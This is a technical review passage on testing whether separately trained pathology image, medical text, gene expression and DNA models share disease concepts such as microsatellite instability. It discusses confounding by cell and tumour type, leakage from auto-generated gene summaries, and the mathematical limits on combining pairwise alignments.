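Only some features of MSI are visible on a slide. The immune response and mucus appear both on the slide and in the RNA, so image and expression models could share those concepts. MLH1 silencing appears in the RNA but has no known appearance of its own on the slide, so an image model could predict low MLH1 only from the features that tend to accompany it.

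### Cell type or gene?

An image can predict a gene's activity without showing anything about the gene itself. The method in *Cell-Type Prototype-Informed Neural Network for Gene Expression Estimation from Pathology Images* (2026) makes use of this. It estimates the mix of cell types from the image and combines this with each type's average expression from single-cell data. In simplified form, the prediction for one gene is

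ŷ = Σ pₖ μₖ

where pₖ is the share of cells that belong to type k and μₖ is the gene's average level in that type. Suppose an immune gene averages 10 copies in lymphocytes and 1 in tumour cells. A patch with 60% lymphocytes gets a prediction of 6.4, and one with 10% gets 1.9. These predictions could correlate well with the measured values, although the formula treats all lymphocytes as identical. Two models that both represented only cell types could likewise appear to share hundreds of gene-specific concepts.

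*Diffusion Generative Modeling for Spatially Resolved Gene Expression Inference from Histology Images* (2025) points out that cells of one type can differ in state and gene activity. The informative comparison is therefore between cells of the same type. With Xenium data, researchers could select only the tumour cells and correlate their predicted and measured expression. A predictor based only on cell type would give every tumour cell the same value, so cell type alone couldn't explain a positive correlation. With Visium data, researchers could subtract the expression expected from each spot's cell mix and test whether the image predicts the remainder.

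*Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.643 for the genes that vary most across the tissue. Its average correlation over all genes was 2.67 times the baseline's. Genes that vary strongly across tissue often mark a cell type, so a correlation over all the cells could still largely reflect cell type rather than disease.

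For MSI, the comparison also has to be between patients, because MLH1 is usually silent in all of a tumour's cancer cells and comparing cancer cells on one slide would show little. Researchers could average measured and predicted MLH1 expression separately over each patient's cancer cells, then compare colorectal cancers with and without MSI. They should leave out other cells because lymphocytes still make MLH1, and a patch full of them could hide the silencing. The predictions might still rely on nearby lymphocytes, so researchers should compare tumours with similar numbers of them.

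Measurement noise makes any comparison within a cell type difficult. In lung tissue, *Resolving cell states in spatial transcriptomics with SCATTER* (2026) divided the Xenium cells into two halves and compared how expression within each cell type varied across the section. The average correlation between the halves was 0.14 for the smaller gene panels and 0.03 for the panel of about 5,000 genes. By the earlier formula for noisy measurements, even a perfect prediction of the true expression would correlate with the full data at only about 0.50 for the smaller panels and 0.24 for the larger one. A weak result within one cell type could therefore come from noise in the RNA data and not from the image model. Averaging over many cancer cells per patient would reduce this noise, and would lose little information for MLH1 because the silencing usually affects all of a patient's cancer cells.

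## Medical text and genomic models

Researchers can pair genomic data with medical text that describes a gene, a sample of cells or a DNA variant, and each pairing tests a different concept.

| Pair | Concept | Link to a patient's disease |
|---|---|---|
| A gene and its written description | What the gene does | None: the description of MLH1 is the same for every patient |
| An expression profile and its annotation | Cell type, tissue or disease | Direct, if the annotation names the donor's disease |
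| A DNA variant and its clinical record | Whether the variant causes disease | Partial: the record describes the variant, not each person who carries it |

Text and gene expression are very different kinds of data, so it helps to know first how well two expression models agree.

### Two expression models

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared scGPT with Geneformer as part of a screen of 141 hypotheses that an AI agent proposed, tested and refined. Both models processed the same cells from three lung and immune datasets, and the agent averaged each gene's embedding over the cells. The models typically shared about 320 genes.

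Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal map W, like the map in GeoWarP, that brings each gene's two embeddings as close together as possible. After this mapping, 40% of genes had themselves as their nearest neighbour in the other model, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Canonical correlation analysis, which can stretch directions as well as rotate them, raised this to 72%. But 19 other methods matched fewer than 1% of the genes correctly.

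These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Procrustes is given the correct pairs and only has to find W. The other methods also had to find the pairs, and 320 genes can be paired in far too many ways to check them all. Genes have names, so researchers always know the pairs, and with known pairs a simple map works for many genes. Kendiukhov's conclusion that translating between the models is impossible at the level of single genes is therefore too strong. However, if the agent fitted and tested the map on the same genes, the 40% and 72% are somewhat too high.

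The models may also share this geometry partly because they processed the same cells, since genes that are active in the same cells tend to get similar embeddings. In a related test on scGPT, one measure of distance between genes improved the detection of regulatory pairs by 1.7 AUROC points, but the gain fell to 0.8 points when the controls had similar co-expression. Under the strictest controls, evidence that scGPT's geometry reflects gene regulation held up only in immune tissue.

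The screen also showed that annotations can inflate a result. A predictor that combined scGPT's geometry with a database of known regulatory relationships gained 9.4 points of AUROC and beat its controls in all 22 tests. Adding more databases raised the gain to 13.4 points, but the predictor then failed to beat its controls in all nine groups of tests.

### Genes as descriptions

GenePT is the best-known way to represent genes with text. In *Simple and effective embedding model for single-cell biology built from ChatGPT*, Chen and Zou (2024) made GenePT by using a general-purpose text model to turn each gene's written summary from the US government's NCBI database into an embedding. GenePT's AUROC for predicting whether two genes share functions was 82%, compared with 66% for Geneformer.

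GenePT can also represent a cell. In the notation of *scELMo*, a later method that includes GenePT as a special case, the cell's embedding is

(1/m) Σ x_g e_g

where x_g is the expression of gene g, e_g is the embedding of its description, and m is the number of genes. Two patients' cells can differ only in the weights x_g. If a researcher compared these embeddings with Geneformer's, some agreement would be inevitable, because both would come from the same expression data. In a tumour with microsatellite instability (MSI), silencing MLH1 would remove only one of thousands of terms from the sum.

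### When the description contains the answer

Many tests of gene embeddings use the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do and where their proteins are found. Curators and software attach its terms to genes, and a probe has to predict these annotations from the embeddings. Some gene summaries come from the same annotations, which is a problem when the embeddings are made from those summaries.

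Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When gene summaries reveal the answers*, measured how often this happens. For 6,172 of 19,256 human protein-coding genes (32%), software generated the NCBI summary from Gene Ontology annotations. The share was 58% for genes with one to ten publications and 6% for those with 101 to 1,000. A text model can therefore get credit for predicting that a protein is in the mitochondria when its input already included that fact.

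The researchers removed the generated summaries, leaving only the symbols of those genes, and refitted a linear probe. The AUROC here is the probability that a term recorded for a gene scores higher than a term not recorded for it.

| Input | Genes with 1–10 publications | All genes |
|---|---|---|
| GenePT's text | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| The same text without generated summaries | 81.9% | 84.9% |
| Gene symbol only | 84.3% | 84.8% |
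| Protein sequence model (ESM2) | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| How common each term is, with no information about the gene | 80.8% | 79.6% |

For little-studied genes, GenePT's text beat the last row by 8.9 points with the generated summaries but by only 1.1 points without them, a loss of 7.8 points. With a small nonlinear probe, the loss was 3.3 points. Removing any description would do some harm, but removing summaries that curators had written for similar genes did much less (5.4 points, against 14.1 for generated ones). The sizes of these effects are provisional because the scoring program mishandled ties and the researchers no longer have the original predictions. The scoring doesn't affect the count of generated summaries.

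Testing only on annotations with experimental support doesn't solve the problem. The software is more likely to use these annotations when it writes its sentences, and the loss grew to 9.8 points. Searching the text for copied phrases doesn't solve it either. When Wu and colleagues replaced the generated summaries with descriptions from UniProt, a protein database, the score for little-studied genes hardly changed (90.5% against 90.9%), although the new text contained only 3% of the terms word for word.

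UniProt's curators also assigned 24% of the manual Gene Ontology annotations for human genes, and their text helped most with the terms they had assigned. A description and a label can therefore come from the same source even if they have no wording in common. But the UniProt text may also have helped because it is informative. Even the generated summaries improved predictions of some laboratory measurements by about 2 points.

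Removing the generated summaries made little difference for well-studied genes such as MLH1. Shared sources remain a problem, because MLH1's descriptions and annotations are both based on the papers that established its role in DNA repair.

### Text and expression models on the same genes

Wu and colleagues also tested separately trained text, expression, protein and DNA models on the same genes. These are the AUROCs for genes with at most ten publications:

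| Model | Gene Ontology terms | Ten other gene properties | Partner genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenePT's text without generated summaries | 83.2% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Geneformer | 72.8% | 73.3% | 58.8% |
| ESM2 (protein sequence) | 87.9% | 69.0% | 59.7% |
| GB.DNA-300M (DNA sequence) | 70.4% | 67.8% | 58.2% |

The ten other properties include whether cells need the gene to survive and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Partner genes are those whose loss has similar effects across 1,178 cell lines. The test measures whether their embeddings are close together.

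The text representation beat Geneformer by 10 points on Gene Ontology terms and lost by 11 points on the other properties, so which looks better depends on the task. Geneformer scored 72.8% on the Gene Ontology terms, which is lower than the score from ignoring the gene and ranking terms by how common they are. But the other properties may favour Geneformer through circularity too, because it is an expression model and two of the ten properties measure how specific a gene's expression is to certain tissues.

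An earlier benchmark, *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings*, found a similar pattern. Embeddings based on the literature did better than those based on genome-wide experiments at predicting curated lists of disease genes, but not at predicting signals from genome-wide association studies, which scan the genome for variants linked to a trait. The literature-based embeddings were also biased towards well-studied genes.

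These comparisons of accuracy don't show whether the models agree, since two models can both score 73% and be right about different genes. To test for a shared concept, researchers would have to correlate the text and expression probes' scores across genes, as the earlier tests did across patients. The number of publications about each gene would confound the result, much like the hospital in those tests, so researchers would need to compare genes that scientists have studied about equally.

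### A fair test with newly characterised genes

A gene description can't state a function that was unknown when it was written. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* therefore tested text embeddings on 277 sets of related genes that a database had added after the source text appeared. The embeddings did about as well on these as on older sets, which is evidence against simple copying from the descriptions. But a new set can consist of well-known genes whose descriptions already show that they are similar.

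Wu and colleagues show that a probe's performance depends on the date of the text. They trained probes on annotations from February 2025 and tested them on genes first annotated with the benchmark's vocabulary after that date. The generated sentences raised the AUROC from 80.0% to 86.1% in summaries from October 2026, because the software had by then included the new annotations, but gave no benefit in text from 2023 (78.9% with them and 79.8% without).

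A stricter test used 137 genes with at most five publications and no experimental annotations in January 2023. The task was to predict the experimental annotations they gained later. With a nonlinear probe, ESM2 scored 91.4% and text available in January 2023 scored 87.7%. A list of each gene's earlier annotations, which curators or software had inferred without an experiment on that gene, scored 88.9%. Much of what the later annotations added was therefore predictable from old records. With a linear probe, the January 2023 text scored 73.2% and Geneformer scored 66.6%.

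Gene names are another source of leakage, because related genes often have similar names. Hiding the names lowered the frozen text's score by 24 points. A fair test would hide them and keep whole gene families out of the training set. The text encoder would also have to predate the discovery, because a newer one may have learned about it in pretraining even if the description doesn't mention it.

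The labels should come from an experiment performed after the cutoff. Wu and colleagues could determine only when an annotation entered the database, and the experiment behind it may be years older. The baselines would be a list of earlier annotations and the frequency of each term.

However it is designed, such a test would work poorly for genes that nobody has studied, because there is almost no text about them for a text model to learn from. The most useful genes for the test are probably those with a few papers on one aspect of their biology and a recent experiment on another.

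### Expression profiles with written annotations

Annotations of cells and tissue samples can name a disease, so this pairing is more relevant to patients. In *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*, Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues (2025) built CellWhisperer from 1,082,413 expression profiles with written descriptions. About 705,000 profiles came from a public archive of RNA studies, and the rest were averages over groups of single cells. A language model wrote each description from the sample's records.

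CellWhisperer joins Geneformer to BioBERT, a biomedical text model, through added layers that map both into a shared 2,048-dimensional space. Contrastive training brings each gene expression profile close to its text description. In a retrieval test, the average AUROC was 92.7%, which means that among 1,000 candidates, about 73 would rank above the correct one on average. The model therefore finds the right kind of sample more reliably than the exact sample.

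The researchers also classified samples by comparing their profiles with written labels, without further training:

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20 common cell types | 94% |
| All 177 cell types in the same dataset | 91% |
| 229 disease subtypes | 82% |
| Tissue of origin, in the disease dataset | 87% |

For cell types, CellWhisperer did better than a standard method based on marker genes and about as well as three expression models given extra training for the task. It worked about as well when the researchers replaced Geneformer with scGPT or another expression model, so the result doesn't depend on one model's geometry.

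The disease result is the most relevant to shared disease concepts but the hardest to interpret, because part of the 82% may come from recognising the organ, as with tumour type and APC mutations. A test for MSI would again have to be limited to colorectal cancer.

The descriptions may also leak information about the study. Their source records included experimental methods and project abstracts, which samples from the same study often share. Contrastive training could match these details to the study's technical bias in the RNA, just as it could match a hospital's stain to its report template. *BioVERSE* (2025), which aligns biological models with a language model, uses part of the same collection, so it couldn't serve as an independent check. Its protein descriptions come from Gene Ontology terms, so they have the same problem as gene summaries.

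Joint training may also lose gene-level detail. *ELISA* (2026) argues that text dominates CellWhisperer's embedding space, so the embeddings lose information such as which genes differ between groups of cells and by how much. ELISA, a search system for single-cell data, keeps text embeddings and gene statistics separate and sends each query to one or the other. For a shared concept of MSI, the lost detail could include low MLH1 expression, which the description of a tumour sample may not mention.

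As with jointly trained image and text models, CellWhisperer's results don't show what Geneformer and BioBERT had in common before joint training. A test with both models frozen, as in ReLATE, could show that.

### Disease-causing variants in DNA models

Most probes of DNA sequence models take their labels from ClinVar, a public database that records whether genetic variants reported by laboratories are thought to cause disease. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the most accurate of these, a probe on Evo 2 that the AI company developed with the Mayo Clinic. It had an AUROC of 99.7% on 839,000 single-letter variants and 99.1% on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data.

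Like the Evo 2 score Δ, the probe compares the variant sequence with the reference, but it uses the difference between their embeddings instead of their probabilities. Averaging over positions would hide whether two features change at the same position, so the probe uses the features' covariance, which measures how they change together. Because covariance multiplies features, the probe can detect patterns that a linear probe on the averaged embedding would miss.

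The 99.7% score may partly come from recognising the type of variant, since some types, such as those that cut a protein short, are usually harmful and others rarely are. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, a post by the Goodfire user ching-goodfire, reports a narrower test, using only variants that change one amino acid. The training set contained none of the test proteins or their close relatives. A probe on a protein model scored 94.8%, although the gap between the two scores may partly reflect the difference in models.

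Results for single genes can be weak evidence. In a test of another protein model, the AUROC for the gene PTEN was 100%, but the test included only two harmless variants (*Evolutionary Curriculum Learning Improves Biological Sequence Modeling*, 2026).

A second database isn't necessarily an independent check either. According to *EnTao-GPM* (2025), the disease-causing labels in HGMD, a commercial collection, match ClinVar's 97.2% of the time. Laboratories may also count computer predictions based on evolution as supporting evidence when they classify a variant, and Evo 2 learned from evolution too. Experiments that measure the effects of many variants in one gene are a better test. Goodfire reports that its probe transfers to such data for BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR.

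The choice of layer also affects any comparison. Cho, Kim and Kim (*Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*) measured how far 8,008 variants shifted the embeddings in each layer of Evo 2 and a version of the Nucleotide Transformer. In both models, the layer that best separated harmful from harmless variants on its own was not the layer that a classifier using all the layers relied on most.

For MSI, these probes can detect an inherited MLH1 variant, but not the more common silencing of the gene by methylation.

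### Matching variants with text

Goodfire does connect Evo 2 to language. Additional probes predict known features of the DNA, such as splice sites, where the cell cuts and joins RNA. The changes in these predictions from the reference to the altered sequence form a profile of what the variant may disrupt. A language model then uses this profile, along with information about the variant and gene, to write an explanation. On 154 well-established variants, another language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2's predictions. The profiles appear to improve the explanations, but this method translates one model's output into words and doesn't test whether a separately trained text model represents the variants in a similar way.

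In *Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome*, Niu, Bryan and colleagues (2025) produced text embeddings of genetic variants that could be compared with a genomic model's embeddings. They used three databases to write short descriptions of 8.9 billion possible variants, then embedded the descriptions with text models. Their tests mainly show that the embeddings preserve what the descriptions say. For example, a classifier identified a variant's chromosome from its embedding with more than 99% accuracy, but the description states the chromosome.

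If a variant has a ClinVar classification, the description includes that too, much as a pathology report may state the MSI result. Many descriptions also include scores from other prediction software.

Neither project compares a DNA model's embeddings with text embeddings of the same variants. *A Geometric Perspective on Zero-Shot Variant Effect Prediction Across the Central Dogma* comes closer in design because it tests DNA, RNA and protein models on the same 105,224 ClinVar variants, but all three take biological sequences as input.

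Researchers could run the missing test by combining existing resources. They would remove the verdicts, disease names and prediction scores from the descriptions, then correlate text and DNA probes within one gene and one type of variant. Otherwise, both probes could succeed by recognising a gene in which most recorded variants are harmful. But the remaining text might contain too little information. In a sample of 1.5 million relatively well-studied variants, most descriptions gave little more than the position, the nearby gene and a software score.

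A case from leukaemia suggests what a fuller match might look like. In some patients, a small insertion near the gene TAL1 switches it on. Noll-Walker and Chen describe how AlphaGenome predicted from the altered DNA that a regulatory element would form and TAL1 expression would rise. An expression model could represent the high TAL1 in the patient's cells, and a text model could represent a written account of the mechanism. But scientists had already established this mechanism, so it would be an easy case for the text model. A variant whose effect a laboratory measured only after the text model was trained would be a much better test.

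## Why agreement between pairs does not give one common space

Most studies compare two kinds of model at a time: images with text, images with gene expression, or text with genomic data. An image model and an expression model may not agree about microsatellite instability (MSI) even when both agree with the same text model, because the image and text models can share one part of the concept while the text and expression models share another.

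### Three scores for one concept

Suppose a researcher fits an MSI probe in each model, so every patient has an image score (A), a text score (B) and an expression score (C). The correlations of the text score with the other two limit how low the third correlation can be:

r_AC ≥ r_AB·r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

Changing the minus sign before the square root to a plus gives the upper limit.

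| Both known correlations | Lowest possible r_AC | Product of the two | Highest possible r_AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, explains the geometry by treating a correlation as the cosine of an angle. If the image and expression scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with the text score, each is about 46° from it. If they also lie on opposite sides of it, they are about 91° apart, so their correlation with each other is −0.02.

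For a medical example, suppose that among tumours with MSI, the amount of mucus varies independently of the strength of the immune response. The image score follows only the mucus, the expression score follows only the immune response, and the text score is the sum of the two because reports mention both. The text score then correlates at 0.71 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. A reader's comment on *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (Giles, 2015) makes the general point that a sum of two independent variables correlates with both. Real slides also show lymphocytes, so real image and expression scores would rarely be completely uncorrelated.

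According to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two of the correlations among three variables determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Two correlations of 0.7 fall just short, since their squares add up to 0.98, and many correlations between images and gene expression are much lower than 0.7.

The worst case isn't the most likely one. One comment on the LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive* estimates the third correlation as the product of the known ones when nothing else is known. Another recommends asking what causes the correlations. Two variables that each correlate with a third often correlate with each other if the third is their common cause, but not if it is their common effect. MSI is a common cause of signs in the slide and the RNA, which makes them more likely to agree. A pathology report, however, is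 partly a common effect, since the pathologist writes it after seeing both the slide and the laboratory results. Agreement with the report is therefore weak evidence that the slide and the RNA agree with each other.

Shared labels can hide the problem. In the earlier example, 15% of tumours have MSI and score two within-group standard deviations higher than the rest. If the three pairwise correlations are 0.7, 0.7 and 0 among tumours of the same MSI status, they are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.34 across all patients. All three are then positive, but two otherwise unrelated scores trained on the same labels would also have a correlation of 0.34.

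The bound also assumes that all the correlations describe the same patients. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, consider what the bound implies for variables measured in different studies. In medicine, those studies may cover different hospitals or tumour types, in which case the bound no longer holds. Small samples weaken it further. A correlation of 0.9 estimated from 15 patients has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.97. If both true values are at the lower end, the guaranteed minimum for the third correlation falls from 0.62 to below 0.05.

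### Maps around a triangle

A common space has to line up everything the models represent, not just one score. Let T_AB map image embeddings into the text model's space, T_BC map text embeddings into the expression model's space, and T_CA map expression embeddings back to the image model's space. If the maps are invertible and consistent, any image embedding x that goes around the triangle returns to its starting point:

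T_CA(T_BC(T_AB(x))) = x

Maps that go through a common space always meet this condition. Suppose P_A, P_B and P_C carry the three models into the common space. The map from images to text applies P_A and then P_B⁻¹. The next map starts with P_B, which cancels P_B⁻¹, and the same happens at every corner. But maps can meet the condition without matching the right patients. For example, three maps that leave every number unchanged meet it even if the models have nothing in common, so researchers also need to test each map on new pairs.

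If all three maps were exact for the same patients, the triangle would close. It fails to close when the maps contain errors or when researchers fit them on different patients. Both are likely here. Slides paired with reports usually come from hospital archives, images paired with local gene expression from spatial studies, and expression profiles paired with descriptions from public RNA collections.

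Errors can also grow along the way. If T_AB is off by at most e_AB, T_BC is off by at most e_BC, and T_BC stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then

two-step error ≤ L·e_AB + e_BC

If each map has an error of 0.1 and L = 3, the limit is 0.4 for two maps and 1.3 for three. Rotations don't stretch anything, so the limit for three of them would be 0.3.

Maps fitted by least squares also shrink scores. When two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.7, the best linear prediction of one is 0.7 times the other. If all three pairs have this correlation, a score of 1 mapped through the three embedding spaces and back to the first returns as 0.7³ = 0.34. The original score is lost even though every pair agrees equally well, so researchers should allow for this shrinkage or use rotations. Embeddings of different lengths also prevent full recovery, because a linear map from 1,280 numbers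 to 768 discards at least 512 dimensions that no later map can restore.

A chain of maps can still be more accurate than a direct map. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, matched the coordinates of language models from different training runs, in tests where the correct matches were known. For one model, chaining the matches between successive saved versions recovered 91.1% of the coordinates after 1,500 training steps, compared with 60.3% for matching the final versions directly. For another model, the chain was 17.8 percentage points better than direct matching after 200 steps but 3.4 points worse after 1,500, because a few links had failed. Chaining works well when each step is small and nearly exact, but a step from slides to reports is large and inexact.

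More encouragingly, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) tested models that learned from matching images and captions, as CLIP did. Maps fitted between models A and B and between B and C combined reliably into a map from A to C, without any fitting on that pair. The maps were rotations or reflections, and the tests used everyday photographs. All the models had similar training on the same two kinds of data, so the result is weak evidence about separately trained models of slides, reports and RNA.

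### What one modality can't predict

Some of the mismatch between two models is impossible to remove. A theorem in *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) considers an "anchor" model that stays fixed while another modality's model tries to match it. Both embeddings are whitened, which means that their directions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If both have k dimensions, the average squared distance between matching samples, after the best possible rotation, is at least

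2k(1 − ρ)

Here ρ measures how well the other modality can predict the anchor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The limit holds for any training method and any number of pairs. In the paper's example, the anchor represents the shape and colour of an object, but the texts mention only the shape, so no text model can match the colour.

Suppose the anchor is a text model with 100 dimensions, and slides predict 60 of them perfectly and the other 40 not at all. Then ρ is 0.6 and the distance is at least 80, compared with 200 for two unrelated models. If expression also predicts 60 dimensions, the two sets must overlap in at least 20. If each modality predicts only 50, the sets need not overlap at all. As with the correlations, both pairs can have a lot in common even when all three models share little.

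*The "Law" of the Unconscious Contrastive Learner* (2025) raises a related problem with training on A–B and B–C pairs when few A–C pairs exist. Earlier work assumed that A and C would then align. This is trivially true if each item in one modality matches exactly one item in each of the others, but medical data rarely work that way. If the reports for 1,000 tumours fell into ten standard wordings, with 100 tumours for each, even perfect maps from slides to wordings and from wordings to expression profiles would leave 100 candidate profiles for each slide. A direct map from slides to expression might do much better, because it could use details that the reports leave out.

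### One complicated map or many simple ones

A single map between two models can fail because it may have to be very complicated, or because simple maps may work well for each group of patients but differ between groups. Sloboda (2026) proposes a measure for each kind of failure in *Sheaf-Laplacian Obstruction and Projection Hardness*.

**Projection hardness** is the complexity that a single map needs to reach a chosen accuracy. The researcher whitens the embeddings and arranges the possible maps in order of complexity, for example by the number of units in a small neural network. The hardness of going from a to b is then

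H(ε) = the smallest complexity at which some map g has (1/n) Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² ≤ ε

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two embeddings of patient i, and ε is the error that the researcher will accept.

**Obstruction** is the amount by which locally fitted maps have to change from one region of samples to the next. It requires a graph in which links connect similar patients. This graph has to be the same for every pair of modalities, or the results won't be comparable. Each patient v gets a map with its own parameters w_v, and obstruction is the smallest total change across the links that still gives acceptable accuracy:

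C(ε) = min Σ ‖w_u − w_v‖² over all links between patients u and v, with average error ≤ ε

If one set of parameters works in every case, none of them need to change and the obstruction is 0. The "sheaf" in the title is a mathematical structure for checking whether local pieces fit together into a whole.

### Two groups that need opposite maps

Suppose each model represents a patient by one number, and the local maps simply multiply that number by w. In one tumour type the second model's number equals the first (w = +1), and in another tumour type it has the opposite sign (w = −1). Each group has a perfect map. A link within a group adds nothing to the obstruction, while a link between the groups adds (1 − (−1))² = 4. For perfect accuracy, therefore,

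obstruction = 4 × the number of links between the two groups

With 16 such links, the obstruction is 64. No single multiplier w works for everyone. If the groups are equally large and the numbers have a variance of 1, the best choice is w = 0, which ignores the first model and gives an average squared error of 1.

A more complicated map could succeed if the first model's embedding also encodes the tumour type, because the map could use the type to choose the sign. The information might instead come from a third modality. Suppose a slide either shows a feature or doesn't, a report names one of two tumour types, and a gene is active only if the feature is present in the first type or absent in the second. If every combination of feature and tumour type is equally common, any two of these variables determine the third, but no two are correlated. Testing the modalities in pairs would therefore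 find no relationship. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) likewise argues that pairwise training objectives fall short for three modalities.

Sloboda also shows when local maps can give way to a single one. Among maps of the chosen local type, the best single map has an error of at most

ε + L_w √(C(ε) / (n λ₂))

Here n is the number of patients, L_w is the fastest rate at which the error can change with the parameters, and λ₂ measures how well connected the graph is. For example, with 500 patients, an obstruction of 5, λ₂ = 0.5 and L_w = 1, a single map adds at most 0.14 to the error.

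An obstruction value means little without λ₂. If only one link joins the two tumour types, the obstruction is just 4, even though a single map fails completely. The bound accounts for this because a graph with so few links between its halves has a very small λ₂. For two equal groups with q links between them, λ₂ is at most 4q/n, so the square root is never below 1. If a researcher links only patients with the same tumour type, the obstruction is 0 and the bound doesn't apply, so the researcher could miss the failure that the measure should detect.

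Sloboda demonstrates this dependence with 160 artificial samples and 900 links. As the number of links between groups rose from 1 to 256, replacing links within groups, the obstruction rose from 4 to 1,024, although the data and maps did not change. Randomly assigned signs also gave a high obstruction, so a high value alone is not enough to establish a meaningful division between patients.

All of Sloboda's tests are synthetic and use single numbers instead of embeddings from trained models. Sloboda built the answer into the sign-flip tests, so the match between result and formula in every case confirms only that the calculations work. Nobody has yet shown that obstruction can find real differences between patients in medical data, where the choice of graph would be much less obvious.

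### When a detour is simpler

Agreement can also fail to carry over because the direct map is too complicated. In Sloboda's example, modality a is a number between 0 and 1. Modality c is a zigzag function of a that rises and falls K times, and modality b is the same function of c. The maps are neural networks with one hidden layer, which can bend at most once per hidden unit.

| K | Bends needed for each step through c | Bends needed for the direct map |
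|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 63 |
| 8 | 15 | 255 |
| 16 | 31 | 1,023 |

Each step, from a to c and from c to b, needs 2K − 1 bends, while the direct map from a to b needs 4K² − 1. If K = 8, these are 15 and 255 bends, so a researcher with a limit of 20 units would find a compatible with c and c with b, but not a with b. When Sloboda shuffled the values of c or replaced them with random numbers, the route through c no longer had a consistent advantage.

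This result concerns the complexity of the map from a to b, not the information available to it. The two steps together form a map from a to b with more layers, so a deeper direct network could do the same job. The route through c also loses anything that c leaves out. Text might be a good intermediate between slides and gene expression if the link between them is a diagnosis that reports always state, but it would be a poor one if the link is a feature that pathologists seldom write down.

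### Biological reasons for the failures

Some disease features are private, meaning they appear in only one kind of data. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECAT, a test to separate private features from shared features and from confounders. The researchers applied it to slide and expression embeddings from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. The slide embeddings came from TITAN, a model trained on reports as well as images.

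The researchers trained several joint models on these embeddings and used DECAT to classify signals whose source they knew. One signal came from the part of the expression data with no counterpart in the slides. DECAT never identified this signal as private when applied to two joint models that put everything into a single embedding, one of them trained like CLIP. With a model that separates shared and private parts, it did so 92% to 100% of the time at the strongest settings. DECAT also misclassified confounded signals as shared biology in 94% and 92% of cases with the two single-embedding models.

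In tests on artificial data, such false claims became more common as the sample grew, reaching 22% with 1,000 samples for one of the single-embedding models. A larger study can therefore make a false claim of shared biology look more convincing. These results are a reason to be careful with any common space from contrastive training, since a signal can be easy to find there without being shared.

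Agreement at one scale, such as the tissue spot, doesn't guarantee agreement at another, such as the whole tumour. In every tumour, spots with more lymphocytes might have higher immune gene activity, giving a strong correlation between image and expression. But if all the tumours had the same average number of lymphocytes, that correlation would not help identify which patients have MSI. Combining this spot-level result with a patient-level result for text and expression would therefore join two different concepts.

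The visible signs of MSI vary by tumour type. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-cancer analysis of histopathologic MSI screening based on digital histology image*, trained networks to detect MSI in one cancer and tested them on others. Their best colorectal network had an AUROC of 93% on colorectal cancer, 57% on stomach cancer and 60% on cancer of the womb lining. These networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs, so a pathology model might generalise better.

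*Conserved Immune Topology Improves Pathology Foundation Model Generalization for Cross-Cancer MSI-H Prediction* (Raju, 2026) reports that a classifier on frozen UNI2-h embeddings had an AUROC of 94.0% on colon cancers from the collection used for training and 66.3% on stomach cancers. Tumour type explains only part of this fall, because the AUROC was already down to 78.7% on colon cancers from a different source, and even predictors trained on stomach cancer reach only about 80% on that cancer.

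Raju then added ten numbers per tile that describe how immune-rich areas are arranged, such as how closely they mix with the tumour. This raised the AUROC on stomach cancer to 71.6% and also improved transfer from stomach to colon. The immune response may therefore be the part of MSI that looks most alike in different organs. However, the method found the immune-rich areas by clustering embeddings, and no pathologist checked them.

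Neither study shows a complete reversal like the one in Sloboda's example, which would push the AUROC well below 50%. Two of the 15 colorectal networks tested by Lee and colleagues scored 34% and 36% on stomach cancer, but that test set had only 13 tumours with MSI, so these scores could be due to chance. When a concept direction fails in another organ, it usually seems to become less informative rather than reversing. A single map fitted on all tumour types would still be a compromise between them.

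The number of mutations in a tumour, which MSI raises sharply, also varies with tumour type. Steiner and colleagues could predict from slides whether this number was high, but the AUROC was 24 percentage points lower within single cancer types than across all types. As with APC mutations, tumour type alone could make all three pairs of models agree on this feature.

### Studies with all three kinds of data

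No published study appears to have tested one disease concept across all three pairs of separately trained image, text and expression models in the same patients. Several projects have used the data needed for this test, but for other purposes.

The closest example is mSTAR, a pathology model trained on slides, reports and gene expression from 10,275 patients with 32 types of cancer (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Knowledge-enhanced Whole-slide Pathology Foundation Model*). Adding either reports or expression to the slides improved survival prediction by a similar amount, and adding both improved it further. But as with TITAN, agreement after joint training isn't independent evidence. The training also pulled samples of the same cancer type closer together, which would make tumour type an even stronger confounder in a test for MSI.

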